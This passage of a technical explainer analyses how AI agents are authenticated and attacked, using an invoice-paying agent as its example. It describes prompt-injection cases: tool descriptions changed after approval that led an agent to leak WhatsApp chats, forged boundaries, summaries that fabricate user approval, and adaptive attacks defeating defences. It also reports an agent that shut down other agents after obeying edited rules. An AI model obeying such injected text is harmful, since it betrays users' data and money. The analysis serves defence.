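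The NSA notes that MCP doesn't enforce any of this. Its message format, JSON-RPC, numbers requests so that a client can match each reply to its request, but a retry normally gets a new number. Only someone who knows what a tool does can decide when two calls request the same payment, so the tool's developer has to build in the check.

### Stolen access tokens

The payment tool also has to verify who is calling. Remote MCP servers with access control normally accept a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it until it expires or the company revokes it.

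DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the IETF standard RFC 9449, ties a token to its holder's key. The harness creates a key pair, and the login server puts a hash of the public key into the token. With each request, the harness sends the token and a short proof signed with its private key. The proof contains the HTTP method, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. Someone who steals only the token can't sign a valid proof, so the payment tool rejects their request.

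A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request. In MCP, every tool call to a server is a POST to the same address, so a proof for "look up balance" looks just like a proof for "pay". A malicious gateway could receive a token with a fresh proof, replace the harmless call with a payment, and forward it. DPoP therefore protects against a leaked token but doesn't replace a MAC or signature on the order. It also doesn't help if an attacker can use the private key on the harness's machine.

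### Tool descriptions that change after approval

The model needs a tool's description before it can call the tool. An MCP server supplies the description, and the harness puts it in the prompt. The model may treat an instruction in the description like any other instruction, even if that instruction concerns another server's tools.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with the code editor Cursor. The user had connected a genuine WhatsApp server and a second server whose tool returned a fact of the day. The second server's description was harmless when the user approved it. The next time that server started, it sent a new description with instructions for the model to send all WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's earlier chats. Cursor didn't notify the user of the change.

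The agent leaked the chat history through the genuine WhatsApp tool without having to call the hostile one. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the leak, because the agent was a legitimate user of the account. Cursor asked for confirmation before sending, but only "Hi" was visible because the rest of the message was far to the right, out of view.

The harness can detect such a change by pinning the description. When the user approves a tool, the harness stores

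digest = H(server ∥ tool name ∥ description ∥ argument format).

It recomputes the digest each time the server sends its list of tools and, if the digest has changed, keeps the new description out of the prompt until someone reviews it. The check has to come before the model reads the text because, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains, a hostile description can influence the agent before any tool call. A signed description wouldn't have helped here, since the attacker ran the server.

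Pinning wouldn't help if the first version was already malicious. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) recommends pinning, but also describes a tool for adding numbers whose original description included instructions for the model to read the user's private keys and pass them in an extra argument. The description's digest would have matched every time. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call but hid most of the arguments. Someone needs to review the full description before the first use, and a reviewer with a long list of tools may miss a malicious sentence.

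A server can also change what its code does without changing the description. The NSA notes that once a user has approved a server, it can often gain new abilities or access to more data without further consent. The company can also pin the program's version if the server is local, but it has to trust the operator if the server is remote.

### Approvals in long conversations

Agents also receive permissions in ordinary conversation. The accountant may write "pay Brandt's October invoice" and later "wait until I've checked it". When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. If the summary omits the second message, the agent may pay too early. A summary can also include a permission the user never gave. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) cites a Codex user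 whose agent's own plan appeared in a summary as something the user had authorised.

Fei and colleagues studied systems that derive permissions from the user's request. In Progent, for example, a model reads the latest user message and lists the tools and arguments that the agent may use, and separate software enforces the list. But when Claude Code and Codex compact a conversation, they insert the summary as a user message, as they did in all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded. Progent's model then reads the summary as if the user had written it.

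In one example, a user asks a banking agent about their spending in March. One transaction contains a hidden instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because the user only asked a question. The summary then lists the transfer as unfinished work. Progent reads the summary and permits one transfer, the payment to the attacker.

Strong models usually recognise such instructions, and they marked the attacker's details as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them. They rarely did so when the attacker wrote plain data instead. In another test, the user gave their landlord's account number, a forged notice gave a different one, and the user asked the agent to pay the rent after compaction. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the account in the forged notice in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did. Permissions based on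 the user's own words never allowed it.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts an account number from a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. For any system that sees only the text,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far they differ on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker copies the landlord's style perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system accepts both numbers equally often.

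Their solution is to give the agent the summary but derive its permissions only from the user's authenticated messages. When message number i arrives, the harness computes

w_i = MAC(K₁, session ∥ i ∥ source ∥ text).

At each compaction, trusted software copies all m messages word for word and computes a second tag over the complete list:

σ = MAC(K₂, session ∥ compaction number ∥ m ∥ list).

Before new permissions are derived, a gate checks all the tags, the order of the messages, and whether the number of messages, m, matches the harness's own count. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions. The tags on individual messages prevent forgery. The tag over the list stops an attacker from repeating or reordering genuine messages, and the count stops them from leaving out the latest one, which might be "wait until I've checked it".

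Under the usual assumptions about MACs, the system that derives permissions receives exactly what the user wrote, in order, or nothing. An attacker can block the agent but can't influence its permissions. The keys and counters must be inaccessible to the agent, and text that users paste into their messages is treated as their own.

The researchers tested the gate on 40 attacked tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The attacker's action succeeded in seven tasks without the gate, and in none with it when the agent read the summary. When the agent read only the user's messages, one attack succeeded despite the gate, compared with two without any compaction. The gate still permitted the attacker's payment in some tasks where the user hadn't said whom to pay. None of eight attacks on the gate itself got false text through. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

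The agent in these 40 tasks ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. In the rent test, the newer GPT-5.4-mini tried to pay the forged account 34 times, and the gate's permissions blocked every attempt. Nobody has yet tried the gate in a working product.

The MACs are needed only if the messages pass through storage that the agent can write to, such as a session file. A simpler filter modelled on one in Codex, which ignores messages marked as summaries, passed on the same text in all 40 tasks, but it failed when an attacker could plant old messages in a file. The invoice agent's signed approvals avoid the problem if the harness keeps them outside the conversation, since summaries cannot change them there.

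### Binding a result to its call

The payment tool's result needs as much protection as the payment request. Suppose the agent pays Brandt 4,800 euros and Adler 900 euros at the same time, and only Brandt's payment succeeds. If the tool's MAC covers only the status, "paid" or "failed", a malicious gateway can swap the two results. The harness then closes Adler's unpaid invoice and tries to pay Brandt again. The request IDs in JSON-RPC don't prevent this, because the gateway can change them too.

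The tool should therefore include the call in the tag:

tag = HMAC(K, "result" ∥ order's nonce ∥ H(order) ∥ result).

The harness checks the tag against the order it sent and rejects an answer to any other order. The nonce distinguishes two attempts at the same payment, and the word "result" stops an attacker from passing off another authenticated message as an answer. If no valid answer arrives, the harness should record the payment as "unknown" instead of "failed", since the model may respond to a failure by paying again.

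A genuine result can still contain hostile text. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs sent the user a WhatsApp message that began with the characters that normally end a message in the tool's output. The rest of the text then appeared to be outside the message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. The invoice agent can avoid most of this risk with payment results because the harness needs only a status and a reference number. The harness can check that both have the expected form and discard everything else before it writes the next prompt.

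## What a compromised component can still do with valid keys

Any message inside an agent, including a payment result, can have a valid tag and still contain hostile text. If an invoice record from the perception component passes all of the harness's checks, then a holder of that component's key produced exactly those bytes, recently, for the harness.

Each part of that statement depends on a different check, and no longer holds if a developer leaves that check out.

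The checks don't show that the record is true or that the harness should act on it. They also don't show that the perception component made the tag, because anyone with a copy of its key could have made it.

### A stolen key, hijacked code and a hostile invoice

An attacker can exploit the harness's trust in the perception component by stealing the component's key, taking over its code, or sending it a hostile invoice.

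With a stolen key, the attacker can invent invoice records and send them from any machine that can reach the harness. The real perception component keeps working, so the harness may receive two conflicting records or detect a connection from an unfamiliar address. Wang and colleagues' survey of OpenClaw agents describes a similar theft of an access token. OpenClaw's control page read its gateway's address from the link that opened it and connected to that address as soon as it loaded. If the link contained an attacker's address, the browser sent the stored token there. The attacker could then log in to the user's real gateway, loosen its restrictions on tools, and in severe cases run code on the user's computer.

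An attacker who takes over the perception component's code can use its key without copying it, even if a key service holds the key. They can read every invoice, withhold genuine records, and change one account number a month while reporting everything else correctly.

A component whose key and code are both sound can still accurately transcribe a hostile invoice, including a line telling the model to pay a new account. Text like this can spread far. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that took its rules from a document outsiders could edit. After someone changed it, the agent tried to shut down other agents, removed users, and passed on the altered rules.

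Signatures still restrict the attacker in all three cases. The attacker can't send messages in the name of the memory component or the accountant, whose keys they don't have, or secretly change a signed message that passes through the perception component. If the supplier has signed the invoice and the harness checks the original, hijacked code can withhold the invoice but can't raise the amount. A signed log shows which component's key authenticated each false or hostile record, though the company still has to work out what happened.

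| What went wrong | What a new key achieves | What the signed log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the key | It ends the attack once the harness rejects the old key | The perception component's key, although its code did nothing wrong |
| Someone took over the code | Nothing, because the hijacked code can use the new key too | The component that sent the false record |
| The invoice contained instructions | Nothing | The component that passed the text on, but not who wrote it |

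### Signatures and traitors

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out how much signatures help when some participants are dishonest. In their problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants by messenger. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

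Without signatures, a traitor can lie about what someone else said, and one traitor among three generals is enough to make the problem unsolvable. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 has to obey an order to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

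Lamport and colleagues prove that, without signatures, coping with m traitors takes more than 3m generals. Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can cope with one traitor. The lieutenants tell each other what they heard from the commander, and each follows the majority.

With signatures, the number of loyal generals no longer matters. The commander signs his order, and each lieutenant who receives it adds his signature and passes it on. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs two different orders, both lieutenants see them, know that he is the traitor, and apply a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. With m traitors, an order may have to collect m + 1 signatures, including the commander's. At least one signer is then loyal, and he will have made sure the other loyal lieutenants saw the order.

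MACs would not work here, because Lieutenant 1 could have made the commander's tag himself.

Signatures can expose a hijacked perception component in the same way. If it signs a record of 4,800 euros for the harness and one of 48,000 euros for the company's auditors, the two records together prove that something is wrong. But if it signs 48,000 for both, the records will agree on a false amount. Lamport and colleagues describe the same problem with a faulty radar. Their method ensures that all the processors use the same reading, but that reading may be meaningless, so they recommend several separate devices for important inputs. For the invoice agent, a second perception component might expose the first one's false amount, but both would report the same amount from a forged invoice.

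### AttestMCP and the hostile server

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) seems to report a much larger benefit from authentication. In its tests, AttestMCP, the extension to MCP that puts an HMAC tag on every message, reduced the success rate of attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%. The attacker controlled one of the tool servers connected to an agent and could put text in data that the servers retrieved, but couldn't change the model or the application that connected it to the servers.

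Maloyan and Namiot describe three weaknesses in an early version of MCP. A server could claim any abilities without verification. It could also use a feature called sampling to ask the client to run a prompt on the model and label the text as the user's. None of the three applications they examined, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, showed users where such a prompt came from. MCP also set no boundaries between servers, so text from one could lead the model to call a tool on another.

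The tests used five servers, one of them built for the purpose, and three models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Of the 847 attack scenarios, 710 came from two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and 137 were new attacks on MCP itself. For comparison, Maloyan and Namiot also connected the same tools by direct function calls. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

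| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Tampering with a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spreading from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not possible | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Without AttestMCP, the risk rose with the number of servers. One hostile server succeeded in 47.8% of cases when it was the agent's only server and in 78.3% when the agent had five. With five servers, the attack also affected the work of other servers in 72.4% of cases. Each added tool gives the attacker something else to misuse, even if that tool is not malicious.

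The HMAC tags can't explain the improvement. They stop an outsider from changing messages on the way, but this attacker runs a server and has its key, so the hostile messages have valid tags. AttestMCP also includes three other measures:

- A certificate lists what each server may do.
- A label shows which server a sampling request came from.
- The user must approve any flow of data from one server to another.

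These measures restrict what a server with a valid key can achieve, so they probably account for most of the effect. Maloyan and Namiot tested the package as a whole, so their results don't show how much each part contributed.

The AttestMCP evaluation did measure isolation between servers separately. With no isolation, attacks that spread between servers succeeded in 61.3% of cases and the agent completed 94.2% of its tasks. When users had to approve each flow of data between servers, the figures were 31.7% and 87.4%. Blocking all such flows reduced them to 8.7% and 61.8%. AttestMCP is supposed to ask for approval by default, but its reported success rate for these attacks is 8.7%, the same as with a complete block. Its other protections may explain the lower rate, although an exact match would be a coincidence. If the final test did block all flows, it also prevented the agent from completing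 about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

Some of the paper's other figures are also inconsistent. If the same mix of the four attack types produced both overall rates, 52.8% without AttestMCP and 12.4% with it, the second should be at least 13.8%. That minimum comes from a mix of about 92% response tampering and 8% spreading between servers. The abstract also gives the increase in attack success due to MCP as 23–41%, but in the detailed results it is 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, or 53% to 211% in relative terms.

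The reported delay has a similar gap. AttestMCP adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message when the client has to check a new certificate, and 2.4 milliseconds when it has already checked the certificate. The certificate step takes 4.2 milliseconds for a new certificate or 0.3 for a known one, the HMAC takes 0.3 and the nonce takes 0.1, so the listed steps add up to only 4.6 and 0.7 milliseconds. Medians needn't add up exactly, but more than 3 milliseconds is a lot to leave unexplained for a new certificate. Maloyan's other paper on AttestMCP reports a far shorter delay. Even 8.3 milliseconds is negligible next to the model's own response time.

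Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't address a server that has valid credentials and sends malicious content. They also did not test AttestMCP against attackers who tried to get around it, and assumed that users read every approval request carefully.

A malicious server could also obtain a valid certificate. To get one, a commercial provider would have to prove that it owns a web domain, and an open-source developer would have to prove control of an account at a package registry. In a survey of 127 installation guides, Maloyan and Namiot identified packages with names almost identical to well-known ones as the most common way for malicious servers to reach users. Someone who publishes such a package controls the account used to publish it, so they could pass the check.

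### Where verification ends

The harness can verify every message it receives, but the protection ends when the harness copies the text into a prompt. The model receives the standing instructions, the accountant's request, the invoice record and earlier tool results as one long sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably check a MAC itself.

An ordinary program can reject a message with an invalid authentication tag. It can also restrict what a valid message affects, for example by using an invoice's "amount" field only as the amount. But when a model reads the message, any token in the prompt can influence any part of the next tool call, so a sentence in the "supplier" field may change the account number.

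Written rules help a little. When Maloyan and Namiot told the model not to pass data between servers without the user's approval, attacks that spread between servers succeeded in 47.2% of cases, compared with 61.3% without the rule.

Another possibility is to judge each message by its content. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, argue that language models don't do this by themselves and treat all incoming messages alike. They looked for signs of distrust inside the model instead, using attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. For a message with n tokens, they computed

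score = (α₁ · α₂ · … · αₙ)^(1/n),

where αᵢ is the weight on token i in one of the model's attention heads, the parts that calculate these weights. They collected more than 20,000 messages. Some were harmless, and each of the others had a single defect in factual accuracy, logic, relevance, bias, clarity or language quality. Six simple statistical models then learned to recognise the defects from the scores. The resulting filter, A-Trust, removes a message if any of the six gives a high enough probability of a defect. When it is unsure about a fact, it uses another model with access to Google Search.

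He, Dai and colleagues tested A-Trust mainly on groups of agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model. It caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages in ordinary conversations. Asking a model directly to rate each message caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones.

A-Trust has been tested against both tampering on a link and attacks that corrupt an agent itself. When a chain of agents answered physics questions, A-Trust reduced the success rate of link tampering from 92.5% to 14.1%. It was less effective against an attack that rewrote an agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes, where the rate fell only from 69.3% to 51.4%. However, the figures for the corrupted agent seem to count every wrong answer, and the system got 41.7% of the questions wrong even without an attack, or 43.8% with A-Trust switched on. If so, A-Trust cut the errors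 due to the attack from about 28 percentage points to 8, a much larger proportional reduction than in the raw figures.

A-Trust can also remove an agent from the group if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions were suspicious. In the tests, this removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. An attacker who lies in one message out of ten would stay well below the 80% limit.

The invoice agent would gain little from A-Trust. A record with the wrong account number can be logical, relevant and well written. A Google search can't show which account belongs to the supplier, and it might find a website the attacker set up.

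### Authentication tags inside the prompt

Several researchers have tried to extend authentication into the prompt itself. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses HMAC to generate five unpredictable tags for each request. One tag marks the user's instructions and another marks outside text. The other three mark the model's reasoning, its answer to the user, and its answer to anyone else.

FATH lets the model answer every instruction it finds, whereas most defences tell the model to ignore instructions in outside text. The model must sort its answers under the correct tags, and an ordinary program then extracts the answer to the user's request and discards the rest. The tags change with every request, so an attacker can't easily place text under the right one.

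HMAC generates the tags, but no program uses them to verify the outside text. They work as secret labels, and any unpredictable string would work as well. The model still determines which instruction came from the user.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested FATH on GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At most 10% of standard attacks succeeded on Llama 3 and 2% on GPT-3.5. The researchers then wrote an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. It included made-up tags and told the model to put the attacker's answer in the section for the user. This attack succeeded in 26% to 34% of cases on Llama 3, depending on the task, and never on GPT-3.5. In a separate test with simulated tools, none of the attacks worked on either model.

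The researchers also removed parts of FATH to see which mattered most. On GPT-3.5, the adaptive attack succeeded in 6% to 18% of cases when the authentication tags were removed, and in 34% to 56% when the instructions for sorting the answers were removed. The protection therefore depended more on the model following instructions than on the secret tags. FATH also reduced the quality of the answers, from 8.31 to 6.73 out of 10 on Llama 3, as rated by another model.

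Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, used real signatures. A program divides the prompt into segments and wraps each one in a "fence", a pair of markers with a signature, the type of content, its source, the time and a trust rating. The signature covers the text and these details:

σ = Sign(key, H(text ∥ details)).

A gateway checks every fence before the prompt reaches the model, so this protection doesn't depend on the model. If an invoice contains text that imitates the end of its own fence and the start of a trusted one, the gateway rejects the prompt because the forged fence has no valid signature.

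A valid signature doesn't stop a hostile sentence inside a genuine fence marked "untrusted". The signature shows that the company's own software gave the text that rating, but the model still has to respect the rating. Current models have no special training for this, so Peh explained the fences in the prompt. In October 2025, attacks on models from two providers succeeded in 260 of 300 cases without fences and in none with them. Signing and checking took 0.224 seconds in total across 100 samples.

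The 300 cases covered only two types of attack, explicit commands and forged boundaries. Peh did not test attacks hidden in retrieved documents, false claims to be the system, or attempts to persuade the model. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who keeps trying different wording.

*A2AS* (2025) proposes a similar scheme that puts hashes in the tags around each part of a prompt. Software can check the hashes before the model reads the text and reject any part that has changed. Here, too, the check doesn't cover what the model does with the text.

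### What happens when attackers adapt

Newer tests suggest that a persistent attacker can often defeat defences that rely on the model's cooperation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two that work without cryptography. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to pay more attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded about 95% of the time against both. Human testers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

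Unlike a signed fence, spotlighting uses delimiters that an attacker may be able to forge. But with both methods, how much influence the marked text has still depends on the model, and a signature doesn't make the model better at limiting that influence.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which an automatic attacker revised after seeing the results. It took the most successful attack of each kind against each defence, then averaged the success rates over the defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

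Stronger models have the same weakness. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests with an attacker that improved its prompts over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret, Gemini and GPT within ten rounds.

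Only a filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, withstood the attacks. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, this check is easier than the one the invoice agent's payment tool would need, because the filter can search each answer for known secrets, whereas a fraudulent account number looks like any other.

### Signed instructions and a gate outside the model

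Some recent proposals still sign instructions but no longer rely on the model to follow only the signed ones. In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026), a controller separates the signed instructions in a request from all other text. The signed instructions contain templates, each naming a tool and limiting its arguments. The model can read all the text, but a gate outside the model allows only actions that fit a signed template.

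The paper proves that, for any controlled action a that does not fit the signed templates,

Pr[Gate(a) = allow] ≤ ε,

where ε is negligibly small. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. It holds even if a hostile invoice completely controls the model's output, because text outside the signed part can't create or change a template.

The guarantee is only as strict as the templates. If the accountant signs a template that allows payments of up to 5,000 euros to any account, a hostile invoice can redirect Brandt's 4,800 euros to an attacker, and the gate will let the payment through. A template that allows payments only to the account on file would stop this.

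Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, apply the same idea to agents that break a task into smaller ones. Each instruction is a signed message with an identifier, a link to the instruction it came from, and a policy. When the agent writes a new instruction, its policy is the overlap of three others:

policy(new) = policy(parent) ∩ policy(tool) ∩ policy(company).

The new instruction may use a resource only if all three policies allow it, and the strictest limits apply. Permissions can therefore shrink from one instruction to the next but never grow. If the accountant's request rules out changes to suppliers' records, no later instruction can allow them, no matter what the model has read. Separate software enforces these rules before each action.

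Rajagopalan and Rao report that such a system detected every attack in a set covering six categories, with no false alarms. One of them works for a company that sells such a system. They argue that an attacker would have to break the cryptography and could not succeed by clever wording. That is true for attacks that need more permissions than the policy grants.

But the agent signs the new instructions with its own key, including any that it writes because of a hostile invoice. To catch those, Rajagopalan and Rao keep the user's original request with every instruction and suggest using a model to check whether the two still match. This check again depends on how a model interprets text that an attacker may have written. If the accountant asked the agent to pay this month's invoices, an instruction to pay a forged one matches the request, stays within the policy, and has an unbroken chain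 of signatures back to the accountant.

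## Measures that limit a compromised component

An attacker who controls the perception component can sign any invoice record. Even when the component isn't compromised, a malicious invoice can cause it to sign a record the attacker wants. The company therefore has to limit the actions that a validly signed message can trigger.

### Permissions for each component

The simplest limit is a list, kept by each receiver, of the messages it accepts from each key. For the invoice agent, it could look like this:

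| Holder of the key | Receivers accept | Receivers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Supplier's name, invoice number, amount | Payment orders, account numbers |
| Memory | Answers to the harness's lookups | Payment orders, invoice records |
| Harness | Lookups, payment orders | Approvals, changes to account numbers |
| Payment tool | Results of orders it has received | New orders |
| Accountant | Approvals, changes to account numbers | Invoice records |

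The receiver has to make the check, because a hijacked sender would skip any check in its own code. With this list, a hijacked perception component can still report 48,000 euros instead of 4,800, but it can't order a payment or replace an account number. The list works only if the receiver has not been compromised and no two components share a key.

Checking the list takes almost no time, but someone has to write it and keep it up to date. The NSA notes that MCP gives clients and servers no way to exchange role-based permissions when they connect, so developers have to build their own method. Many choose broad permissions instead. Users of the GitHub MCP server, for example, gave its tools blanket access to their accounts, so a compromised tool could copy files from a private repository into a public one. Strict limits can also block useful work. In tests of AttestMCP, full isolation between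 servers prevented about a third of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete.

### The confused deputy

Permissions don't help if an attacker gets a permitted component to act for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

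The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to keep them separate.

His solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a thing and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output file. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply, and could not make the compiler write to it just by giving its name.

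The invoice agent's harness is in the same position as the compiler. It is allowed to pay anyone, and a supplier with no authority to make payments can write an account number on an invoice. With capabilities, the accountant's request would include a signed permission to pay up to 5,000 euros into Brandt's account on file. The payment tool would refuse any order without such a permission, and the text of an invoice can't create one.

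However, if the harness holds permissions for both Brandt and Costa, a hostile invoice may still lead the model to choose the wrong one. Preventing this requires knowing what influenced the choice. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define freedom from such attacks and relate it to information-flow integrity, the property that untrusted data doesn't affect trusted results.

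### Provenance labels and CaMeL

A provenance label records, outside the model, where a piece of data came from. CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, attaches these labels to every value an agent handles. It builds on an earlier design that separates a planning model from a reading model that can't call tools. PerMIT, the defence for agents' memories, uses the same division.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw in that design, which he had proposed himself. When the planning model uses the reading model to find an email address, a hostile document can make the reading model return the attacker's address. The message then goes to the attacker, even though the plan has not changed.

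CaMeL therefore has the planning model write its whole plan as a short program, which a special interpreter runs. If the accountant asks the agent to pay Brandt's invoice 2071, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_invoice(2071)
amount  = ask_reader("total in euros", invoice, type=number)
account = look_up_account("Brandt")
pay(account, amount)
```

The interpreter labels "amount" as coming from the invoice and "account" as coming from memory. Before it runs "pay", it checks the company's policy, which might require the account to come from memory and the accountant to approve any invoice amount over 1,000 euros. A hidden line with a new account number has no effect, because the program never takes an account from the invoice. The line could make the reading model return 48,000 as the amount, but the accountant would see that figure before approving it.

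This measure assumes that the interpreter has not been compromised and that the labels are correct. A hijacked component could label a false record "trusted", so the harness should set the label according to the key that authenticated the record. Even then, a hijacked memory component can return a false account number, and the policy would accept it.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a critique from a security company, Tallam and Miller (2025) put CaMeL's completion rate on the AgentDojo benchmark at 67%. They also point out that CaMeL doesn't stop indirect leaks. For example, if a program repeats a harmless web request a secret number of times, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

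### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks labels, but its model plans one step at a time, so it can respond to what it finds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One says whether it is trusted and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces x and y, the result gets the stricter of each:

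trusted(x, y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If a tool returns untrusted text, the planning model receives only the name of a variable that holds the text, like a handle in PerMIT. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about the text. It can also open the variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the harness blocks any important action, such as a payment.

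FIDES lets the planning model read answers that are too short to carry an instruction. Suppose the accountant asks the agent to check an email for an invoice and file it if there is one. The isolated model may answer only yes or no, so the attacker can influence only one bit. The company can decide whether that is acceptable for filing a document, though it probably would not be for making a payment.

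Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, combining each with several attacks. A basic agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. FIDES did so 21 times without policy checks and never with them. A basic agent with labels and policy checks also stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

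| Setting | Basic agent | Basic agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The loss in banking matters most for the invoice agent. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids once the model has opened an untrusted file. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of variables. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

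The perfect security result has two weaknesses. The researchers labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a company would have to guess which fields an attacker might reach. They also excluded three attacks that the benchmark counted as successful, after reviewing them by hand and deciding that the attacker had not broken the policy.

### What labels miss

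Newer models resist hidden instructions much better, so attackers may turn to false data, such as a false account number on an invoice. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compared the two methods on AgentDojo. Against an agent without extra defences, hidden instructions succeeded in 0.2% of attempts and false data in 49.1%. A filter trained to recognise prompt injection caught none of the 108 false-data texts.

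CaMeL with its normal policies reduced the success rate of false-data attacks to 23.1%, and its strict mode reduced it to zero. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. For example, a program might pay an invoice only if the text contains the word "overdue". Normal mode may not flag the payment, because no value from the invoice enters the payment order, even though the invoice's text determines whether the agent pays. Strict mode still depends on complete policies, which are much harder to write for a real company than for a benchmark.

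Labels also can't settle what to do when the user wants the agent to obey a document. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without policy checks, one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named, so the file controlled the agent. Policy checks blocked every attack in these tests, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with them. In the original tests of CaMeL, one of the two successful attacks was a payment directed by a document, a case CaMeL's designers don't claim to cover. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently built systems fail on much the same cases, and interprets this as a limit of labelling in general.

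An invoice is meant to direct a payment. Labels can ensure that it determines only the amount, but they cannot ensure that the company owes the money. To check this, the harness has to compare the invoice with the company's own orders and deliveries.

Labels can also get lost between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' data from a database, which also contained an instruction to email everything to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated this text as data, had it summarised, and put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the email as well as the Slack message.

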